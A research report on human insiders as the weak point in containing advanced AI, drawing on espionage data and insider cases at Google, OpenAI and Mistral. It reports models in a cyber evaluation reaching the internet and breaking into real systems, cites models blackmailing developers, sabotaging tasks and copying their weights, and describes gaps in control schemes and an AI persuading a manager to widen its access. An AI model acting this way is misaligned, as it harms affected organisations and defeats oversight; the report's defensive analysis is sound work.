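# Human insiders as the weak point in containing and controlling advanced AI

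## What is an insider, and why do people matter to keeping an AI contained?

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. Governments, banks and nuclear sites have long treated insiders as a separate security problem, because an employee who turns against them already has access. Companies that build advanced AI have a similar problem. They run their most capable models inside technical limits, but some staff can change those limits, ignore the related alarms, or copy the models.

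A case from 2026 shows that one wrong setting can give a contained model access to real systems. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests their hacking skills by having them attack fictional companies on closed networks. The test prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment, some of the machines were online without either company knowing. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

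Nobody betrayed anybody here, and Anthropic puts part of the blame on the models' own recklessness. But in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) the company also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. People do the configuring. An engineer with the right to edit that setting could have opened the same path on purpose, or as a favour, or because somebody plausible asked. (All this is the company's own account. In September Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.)

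Other software limits work the same way. A sandbox, meaning an isolated computing environment, confines a model only as tightly as its rules require, and people write those rules. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used what the leading AI companies publish about their safety arrangements to reconstruct who may do what at a typical developer, and who checks. The companies describe their access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes and automatic code tests fairly fully, but they don't say who writes the policy that each of these enforces. Reviewers check code one change at a time, so a long run of small relaxations could get through. The published arrangements also give a named party the authority to widen a model's deployment but give nobody the authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues concede that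 the companies may well have people in these roles, but an outsider can't tell whose honesty the limits depend on.

The pressure on people may grow as containment software improves. CPNI, the British government's protective security agency, wrote in *Reducing Insider Risk* that stronger physical and cyber defences make it more attractive to recruit someone inside an organisation. The same should hold for a well-built sandbox, though this is an inference from other fields and nobody has measured it.

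### Insiders, insider threats and operators

The British literature uses "insider" in two senses, one much broader than the other. For years CPNI used it for someone who "exploits, or has the intention to exploit, their legitimate access" for unauthorised purposes. Most employees never become insiders in that sense. In May 2023 the agency, by then renamed NPSA, widened the definition to any person who has, or once had, "authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources". *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) notes that this makes everyone an insider. Martin, a former head of CPNI, and Mercer stay closer to the old definition, using the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

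NPSA made the change because careless staff do damage as well as malicious staff, and because most definitions in the research literature concern access and don't mention malice. The agency had also been using the same word for the whole workforce and for its few dangerous members, whom it now calls "insider threats".

From here on, this report uses "insider" in the wide, 2023 sense. An insider threat is an insider who uses their access to cause harm, whether willingly, under pressure or unwittingly. The wide sense lets us ask what share of insiders are threats, whereas in the older, narrow sense all of them are by definition. Older British figures need some care, because CPNI's insider data studies of 2009 and 2013 used the narrow sense and so counted only the culprits.

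An operator is an insider whose job gives power over an AI system, such as setting its permissions, reviewing its alarms or holding its weights. (In nuclear guidance, "operator" means the person or organisation authorised to run a nuclear facility.) Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. A control scheme is the technical and human arrangements meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers have put far more work into the technical arrangements than the human ones. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, complain that work on control schemes tends to treat human overseers as scarce but reliable, and rarely as targets.

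### Which jobs carry the power

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three advantages an insider has over an outsider: access, authority and knowledge. An insider needs only one of them to do harm. At an AI company, these advantages are spread across different people.

- Holders of weights can copy the model. A copy is beyond the developer's reach for good, and Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that whoever receives it can train away the safety measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so the estimate of harm here rests on reasoning and not on a record of losses.
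- Administrators of permissions decide which networks, tools and accounts a model may use. One who misused the job could give a model far more reach than anyone had approved. No safeguard would have to break, because the software would be enforcing the new policy correctly.
- Reviewers of alarms can let a real warning pass, simply by marking it as a false positive. Honest reviewers make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its own had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.
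- Security staff build and run the monitoring, so they know what it records and what it misses. A corrupt one could exempt a person or a model from scrutiny, or help to move weights out.
- Contractors may hold the same access as employees while working on someone else's premises and systems. Anthropic had spent the spring of 2026 hardening its defences, and by its own account the effort missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties. The IAEA would add vendors, inspectors and emergency crews to the list.
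- Executives seldom touch the system but can direct the people who do. They can loosen a safety standard or approve a release over objections. The IAEA's example is a headquarters manager with little physical access to a nuclear site who could still issue a counterfeit delivery order.

Levy and colleagues wrote scenarios around five people at an AI company (a chief executive, a research director, an engineer, a lead security engineer and an analyst who handles alerts) and asked eight researchers to rank the scenarios by risk. Nearly every scenario was ranked riskiest by at least one researcher and least risky by another. Eight is a small panel, but their disagreement gives a company no grounds for guarding one role and neglecting the others.

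The roles also blur over time because employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions, which security people call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer note that insiders who turn against their organization tend to gather access well beyond what their work requires. The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of weights, and cites advice from the research institute RAND to reduce the number of staff with access. Anthropic reports having cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Such cuts reduce the number of people who have to be trustworthy, but some people will always need access to maintain the systems.

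### Five kinds of helper

Suppose an administrator opens a network path to a model that shouldn't have one, which helps the model or people who sympathise with it. She could have done this for any of five reasons.

She may have been persuaded, through argument or a relationship built up over months, that opening the path was right or at least harmless. The AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, is about this kind of helper. She may have been paid, or coerced, say by a threat to expose something or to hurt her family. She may be committed to a cause, believing that the model deserves its freedom or that the public should have access to it, in which case she might act without anyone asking. Or someone may have deceived her into thinking she is fixing a fault.

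A persuaded helper knows what her action does and has changed her mind about whether to do it, whereas a deceived helper is wrong about what it does. Levy and colleagues define "persuasion" as communication that misleads or manipulates, which covers both cases, so their results don't clearly separate the two. Persuasion differs from conviction in where the belief came from, but that distinction is harder to draw if a patient persuader has a year to work.

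The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, alone or in combination, and treats the unwitting insider separately. Revenge and ego don't get their own categories among the five kinds because those describe how help comes about, not what an insider wants. A resentful administrator might accept a small bribe, be easy to persuade, or act entirely alone. A helper also doesn't have to do anything as drastic as opening a network path. The IAEA's "passive" insider only passes on information, and would probably stop if the chance of being identified became high.

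It helps to keep the five apart because they call for different defences. A background check may turn up debts that make someone easy to bribe, but it won't flag an honest engineer who is later deceived.

### When the AI itself is called the insider

Much recent writing uses "insider" for the AI system. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the case for this to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They define an insider as anything that has authorised access and can take actions that damage the organisation. AI models now work on classified American networks, so they meet the first condition. In research settings, models have blackmailed developers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy out their own weights, which is some evidence that they meet the second. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is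 "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, and they object that most existing rules miss it because they define an insider as a person.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already treats both people and AI models as possible insider threats. Delaney and colleagues report that the insider threats signatory companies must guard against include a model that copies itself to outside systems or commits sabotage. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the same short list of requirements includes background checks on staff and sandboxes around models.

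Martin and Mercer compare how several concepts apply to human and AI insiders, and find that access, concealment and outside influence make sense for both. A foreign state can subvert a model just as it can recruit a clerk, and a model can gradually gain more access, as an employee can. The measures an organisation takes after granting access also apply to AI with little change: access controls, automated monitoring, reporting channels and investigation of leads.

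Checks made before granting access transfer badly from people to AI models. A model has no identity papers, criminal record or former employers, so Martin and Mercer substitute tests of its behaviour and an examination of its training data. This is an improvement in one respect, because a tester can run far more trials on a model in a day than on a job applicant. Intent is harder to pin down in a model, since it might come from the design, the instructions, or neither. Punishment is harder still, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to hold a model accountable. The IAEA expects most insiders to stop when they risk being identified, but that assumes they fear the consequences. Even for people, whom security staff understand through a century of psychology and decades of casework, Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk flimsy. In 2025 they were confident that a model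 was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner planned to retire it, but the blackmail and self-copying that Pistillo and colleagues list make that harder to assume.

"Functionally indistinguishable" is therefore too strong. An AI and a human insider could do the same damage, but preventing it takes different measures. Delaney and colleagues handle this better. They ask about means, motive and opportunity in both cases, but treat misbehaviour by the AI separately from threats by staff. This report also separates the two, and "insider" always means a human.

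The two risks combine when a model gets a person to act for it. Martin and Mercer give a small, believable example, in which an AI tells a systems manager that it can't do its assigned work without wider access, and the manager grants it.

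## Who betrays an employer's trust, and why?

Most of the quantitative data on people who betray an employer comes from cases of American spies. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. A year later the Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, to study misconduct by people with security clearances, and it has kept a database of American spies ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) is the largest public study of that database and covers 209 people.

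Courts convicted most of the 209 of espionage or a related offence. Herbig also includes people who defected, killed themselves, won immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, where the evidence of spying was clear. She drew mainly on newspapers, biographies and other published sources, and several coders categorized the information over the years. She groups the spies by when they began, with 68 starting between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015. In the last group, 61 were men, 51 were civilians, and half were 40 or older when they started.

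The figures cover both insiders and the people who used or helped them, so not everyone counted betrayed an employer. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 29 held no security clearance at the time, including a taekwondo instructor and a pizza parlour clerk. Of the 62 people without clearance over the whole period, a third relied on an accomplice who had it, and a quarter passed on material that wasn't classified.

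### How many did it for money?

Herbig's coders assigned each spy one or more motives and, where there were several, identified the main one. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States. PERSEREC's first report, in 1992, called this category "ideology", which covered commitment to a rival political system such as communism. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, widened it to include national and ethnic ties.

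The table gives the number of people in each group, counted in three ways from Herbig's figures.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, as the only motive | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| Money, as the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Money, as any part of the motive | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties, as the only motive | 8 | 3 | 9 |
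| Divided loyalties, as the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Divided loyalties, as any part of the motive | 17 | 18 | 30 |

Whether money remained the leading motive for spying after 1990 depends on how motives are counted, and journalists have not always said which count they used. Two of them reported on an earlier edition, Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), which covered 173 people. The Washington Times (2008) wrote that 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990 acted solely or mainly out of ideology or foreign allegiance, against 10 for money. Washingtonian wrote that divided loyalty was the sole motive in 20 per cent of cases before 1990 and 57 per cent afterwards. But 57 per cent of 37 people is 21, more than the 17 for whom loyalty was the sole or main motive. The magazine's figure only makes sense as a share of the spies who had a single motive,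 a much smaller group.

The 2017 report is easy to misread in a similar way. Its summary calls money a motive "for 28%" of the recent group, but 28 per cent is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded, and most of these spies had more than one. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 spies, or 55 per cent.

After 1990, spies' motives shifted from money towards divided loyalty, though less than the press described. The share of spies with some divided loyalty rose from about a quarter to 45 per cent. Money became a less common motive after peaking in the 1980s, when many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and mostly failed. In the 2008 edition of PERSEREC's study, loyalty was clearly ahead of money as the sole or main motive, but by the 2017 edition the two were almost level (25 people for money, 24 for loyalty). If PERSEREC did not recode the first 37 people, then of the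 30 it added later, 15 acted solely or mainly for money and only 7 out of divided loyalty.

Herbig attributes the shift partly to easier travel and communication, which keep foreign ties alive, and to a larger number of people with such ties in sensitive jobs. Part of the shift also comes from what prosecutors and researchers now count as espionage. Herbig notes that her database now includes leaks, export violations and unregistered work for foreign governments. Eleven people in the recent group are included only because they were foreign agents, compared with one from the 1980s, and people who secretly work for a foreign government will often feel some attachment to it. Immigration does not fully explain divided loyalty, since 13 of the 30 recent spies who showed it were born in the United States.

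### Pay, recruitment and timing

Spying paid badly. Of the 172 people for whom Herbig has payment records, 94 received nothing. The authorities stopped half of those 94 before they could deliver anything, and only 24 went unpaid because they were acting from commitment and didn't ask for money. Since 1990, only three people are known to have received more than $100,000, and nobody has made a million.

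More spies volunteered than were recruited, by 120 to 87 over the whole period and by 39 to 27 since 1990. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends and relatives recruited the other 30. A company that warns its staff only about approaches by strangers therefore leaves out about a third of known recruitment.

According to Herbig and Wiskoff, very few spies already meant to spy when they applied for access to secrets. Nearly all decided later, as their needs and circumstances changed. Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer, had been at a US Army arsenal for 16 years when he began taking classified documents home for an Israeli official to photograph. A few people were already spies when they took the job, and some of them did a great deal of damage. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and his wife in the late 1970s and told him to look for work that would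 give him access to secrets. He found it at the State Department and spied from there for more than 20 years.

### A list of motives and a path

Intelligence officers have a traditional but only partly correct list of what can lead people to betray an employer, abbreviated to MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other pressure) and ego.

Herbig's figures support money and ideology as motives, if ideology includes loyalty to a country or cause, but give little support to compromise. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began before 1980 and for nobody since, and it played any part for only 11 of the 209. Herbig explains the decline by noting that the Soviet bloc no longer holds people's relatives behind a closed border and that the threat to expose someone as gay has lost most of its force. Ego, which she codes as a wish for recognition, was hardly ever the main motive,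 but it played a part in 18 of the 67 recent cases.

MICE omits two motives that were far more common than coercion. Disgruntlement, usually with an employer, played a part for 59 people. Ingratiation, the wish to please a friend, lover, relative or handler, played a part for 40, more than half of whom began after 1990. A recruiter might count both as ego, but that would make the category too broad to be useful.

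Real cases also mix motives. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was paid, persuaded and deceived by Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman he met in 2006. Kuo bought him dinners, paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling, and offered the prospect of a partnership in a defence consultancy after he retired. He also told Bergersen that the documents he handed over were going to Taiwan, when they were going to China. Even apparent greed may have another motive behind it. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, later said the money mattered for what it showed about him.

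Motives alone don't explain why one person with debts steals and many others don't. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers tried to explain the difference in a 2015 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Their "critical path" model starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or reacting badly to setbacks. Stress follows, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion. The person then begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the employer ignores the signs or makes things worse by handling them badly. The risk of a hostile act grows as these elements accumulate, and in principle an employer could interrupt the sequence at several points.

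Some evidence supports each element. Herbig summarises a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University comparison of espionage and computer sabotage, which found that most of the culprits in both crimes shared certain predispositions, that stressful events raised the risk in most cases, and that in many cases the employer had overlooked or never noticed broken rules. In PERSEREC's own data, 68 of the 209 spies were reported to be struggling with debt. Of the 150 spies known in 2001, Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 had gone through a personal crisis in the months before they began spying, and that 80 per cent had shown at least one kind of behaviour that security-clearance rules treat as a concern.

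None of these figures has a comparison group. Herbig and Wiskoff admit they can't tell whether loyal staff with clearances drank, overspent or divorced any less, and they note that most people have some upset in any eight-month period. Researchers who build a model by looking back from the crime will find stress in nearly everyone, so the path is more useful for deciding what an employer should ask about a troubled colleague than for picking out a future spy.

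Most of the evidence on how employers respond comes from individual cases. In 1983 Jeffrey Carney was an Air Force sergeant in Berlin with high-level access. He was gay in a service hostile to gay men, and he was visibly miserable. By his own account, he told his supervisors that he no longer wanted the job and asked them to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and left his access alone. He began crossing into East Berlin, where intelligence officers took care to be kind to him, and he supplied them with secrets for years. Carney told this story from prison and had reason to blame others, but it fits the model closely.

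A security review can add to the stress that leads someone to betray an employer, as it did for Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer on stealth aircraft. He had a failed marriage and growing debts, and his clearance was due for review. He feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his job, so he tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union. The buyers he met were undercover FBI agents. An employer who treats every sign of trouble as grounds for dismissal may push someone closer to betrayal, and gives everyone else a reason to hide their problems.

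### Montes, Smirnov and Wilkinson

Ana Montes was the US Defense Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on Cuba, and she spied for Cuba for about 17 years. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student, befriended her in 1984 and recruited her, and the next year they travelled secretly to Cuba for training. Montes's motive was ideological. At her sentencing in 2002 she said she had "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". She took little from the Cubans beyond her expenses, and she showed neither the debts nor the sudden wealth common among the spies in Herbig's tables.

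Leonid Smirnov stole weapons-grade uranium to pay for a new refrigerator and a stove, not to serve a cause. He had worked for about 25 years at Luch, a nuclear research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, when inflation after the Soviet collapse wiped out the value of his pay. Over several months in 1992 he took home about 1.5 kilograms of uranium, each time taking an amount small enough to fall within the losses the institute's accounts allowed for. He had no buyer, and the police came across him at the railway station only by luck, while they were after acquaintances of his who had stolen batteries.

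Of the factors in the critical path, only stress explains Smirnov's case well. He was a veteran employee with no obvious predisposition and no quarrel with his managers, who had no warning signs to mishandle. His stress came from a change in the value of his salary, which affected all his colleagues too, so looking for an employee who stood out would have been the wrong way to find him.

Rodney Wilkinson worked at Koeberg, a nuclear power station under construction near Cape Town, and wanted to stop it. He stole a set of its plans and offered them to the African National Congress, then a banned movement fighting apartheid. The ANC asked him to attack the station himself. He got another job there, smuggled in four limpet mines, and set them in December 1982 before leaving the job and the country. The mines exploded over a weekend. They hurt nobody and released no radiation, but they delayed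 the station by about a year and a half.

Wilkinson was a volunteer motivated by a cause, and he had already decided to act when he came back to the site. Many people now think what he did was justified. For the station's security staff, this mattered only because a man with a clear conscience may show less strain than one who is ashamed.

### What the data leave out

Of these three, only Montes is in PERSEREC's database. A South African equivalent based on convictions would omit Wilkinson, who got away and whose name became public only in the 1990s. A study of known culprits can't show how undetected ones behave, and there are reasons to think they differ. In Herbig and Wiskoff's sample, 31 of the 32 people recruited by a foreign service passed information, but only 62 per cent of the volunteers did. Recruits had training and a handler to steady them. If that help also kept some of them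 from being caught, recruits make up a larger share of all spies than of the sample.

The database also undercounts recent long spying careers because it ends in 2015. Someone who began spying in 2005 and will be caught in 2030 can't appear in it. Kadish, for example, stopped spying in 1985, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 2008. Such missing cases may explain part of the decline that Herbig calls "heartening", from 25 people who spied for five years or more in the earliest group to 12 in the latest.

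The number of known spies also depends on government policy. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the 1980s surge to a decision in the 1970s to prosecute more spies openly, and to new laws that made such trials easier. The data on motives are even less reliable. Coders inferred motives from press reports, and the spies had often had years to improve their stories. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective, and in 2008 she told The Washington Times that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend.

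All 209 people in the database were American citizens, and most were after government or military secrets. It contains little information about embezzlers, saboteurs or employees of private laboratories, and none about other countries.

### What to expect of AI operators

Despite those limits, the record gives some idea of which operator might turn against an AI company. That person would more likely be an employee of several years than a planted agent, and would more likely make the first approach than be approached by a stranger. The motives would be mixed and would often include a grievance. Departures can also be a time of risk. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011, retired, and took with him technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese buyer. An engineer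 who holds model weights and has just heard that her project is ending is in much the same position.

The prediction about money is weaker, because many of the spies who sold secrets were in debt or on low military pay, and senior staff at AI companies usually aren't. Their pay doesn't rule out greed or a wish for recognition, and contractors may earn far less, but the PERSEREC percentages can't be assumed to apply unchanged to AI companies. Loyalty is even harder to judge. The coders recorded attachments to countries, movements and faiths, and someone who helped an AI system for the system's sake would fit that category only loosely.

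The type of offence matters most. Nearly everyone in the database was trying to pass information to somebody, so it is a fair guide to the theft of model weights but a poor one to an administrator who widens a model's permissions or a reviewer who dismisses an alarm. Those acts are closer to Wilkinson's, since they can be finished in an afternoon and need no buyer. Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known ways American spies were discovered, and both work best against people who have to keep meeting a buyer, copying documents and explaining where the money came from. An operator who makes one harmful change to a setting may never have to do any of these things.

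## What have insiders done at AI companies, and what do the companies' rules cover?

The best-documented cases of insiders acting against AI companies look more like espionage than sabotage. In each case, someone passed on information or allegedly tried to collect it, without changing what a model could do. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a hidden recorder, and he has pleaded not guilty. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

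### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started at Google in May 2019, working on the software that manages the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential designs for Google's chips and for the systems that make thousands of them work together. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 files of this material to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and May 2023.

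Ding seems to have wanted a better career. By mid-June 2022 the head of a young Chinese company was emailing him about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Within a year Ding had founded a Chinese company of his own, and he didn't tell Google about either company. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

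Google logged file transfers, ran software to catch data leaving the network, and limited the most sensitive documents to staff who worked on the subject. It also compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where their account logged in. Prosecutors had a reason to emphasise these measures, because information only counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The access limits didn't stop Ding, because he needed the documents for his work. Prosecutors say he also converted the files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

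Google first noticed Ding uploading files on or after 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Google did not yet know about the files he had uploaded earlier. Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. It cut off his access and searched his network activity history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them made nineteen months earlier.

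The interview on 8 December was Google's best chance to find the rest of the uploads. The same search, run that day, would presumably have found them. Google instead accepted a signed statement from Ding, and going by the Department of Justice's dates, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing it.

Surveillance footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December, so that he would appear to be at the office. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this while he travelled. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the theft. People often do small favours like this at work, so an insider can easily get help from someone who doesn't know what the favour is for.

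The badge and the signed statement come from the indictment, which is the prosecution's account, but the theft itself is proved. In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. So it would be wrong to describe Ding as a proven Chinese agent, as many headlines from January do.

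On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

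Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry security teams more than reassure them, because even such a clumsy theft went unnoticed for so long at a company with Google's resources.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the Justice Department's announcement. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

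The room had no camera at the time. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors allege that on the same day he left a bag in a different room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The company says it used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reports that OpenAI fired him and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

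If the allegations are true, Alfozan made little use of his digital permissions. He had a building badge and could ask questions without looking odd. Prosecutors say he used a workplace productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. An internal assistant that searches everything an employee may read makes such research much quicker, but it also leaves a record of the questions.

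The gap between two days and Ding's 19 months is probably due more to the methods than to the two companies. Someone can find a recorder behind a television, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and only a log entry shows that it happened.

Alfozan faces a single count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and the complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

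Suspicion of a foreign government's involvement comes from Alfozan's Saudi contacts. Prosecutors say he was often in touch over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, booked by the Saudi government. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found that offer troubling in October and kept him in jail, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan was to put up half the bond and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

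Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) relays an exchange from CNBC about his release. His lawyer's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, and prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation is complete. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. According to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), the trial will start on 20 January 2027 before Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial.

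### The Mistral leak

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days, users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a Mistral model available only as a paid service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and given to a few customers so they could start work quickly.

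The employee didn't need access to Mistral's systems, because Mistral had handed over the weights. People online noticed the leak before the company commented publicly, and by then anyone could have downloaded the file. Mensch could take the leak lightly because the model was old and not especially dangerous, and he suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

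The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft. This leak may be an exception, depending on whether "theft" includes someone misusing a copy their employer received legitimately. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because every customer or contractor that holds weights adds its own staff to the people who must be trustworthy, and the developer neither hires nor monitors them.

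### What OpenAI's staff could see

Some former OpenAI employees said the recorder didn't surprise them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on accounts from five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some believed that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

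Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. For years the repository's size and complexity gave some protection, since a thief would have struggled to find anything. AI agents can now search that much material, so the protection is gone even though nobody changed the permissions. Other companies with large, badly organised archives have presumably lost the same protection.

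OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights. The company has also restricted access to some research documents. One of the sources said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

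These accounts are compatible, since the weights may be well guarded while a great deal of knowledge about how to build the models is open to anyone on the staff. The five sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is old, so their account is better evidence of how OpenAI used to work than of how it works now. But a company wouldn't move a quarter of its production engineers if it thought its security was already good enough.

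### No known accomplice

There is no publicly known case of an employee knowingly helping an AI model escape its limits. The companies that disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026 have not reported any human accomplices. In Anthropic's six test runs, a configuration mistake made the break-ins possible.

A programme aimed only at disloyal staff would not have prevented those six runs. For now, a company that wants to prevent the next incident should start with its own mistakes, by checking that test networks meant to be closed actually are and adding a second barrier in case the first one fails.

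Accomplices could still become a serious problem in the long run. A model that finds an open connection doesn't need a helper, so a sympathiser who wants it to get out has no need to act. That will change as companies close the accidental routes. The absence of cases is also weak evidence that accomplices are rare, because an administrator who widened a permission on purpose could call it an error, and investigators often couldn't tell. A company that logs each change to a model's permissions and has a second person check it would catch some errors and some deliberate changes.

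### Which insiders the rules cover

Most written rules on securing AI concern the theft of weights. The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker its defences should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
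| 2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

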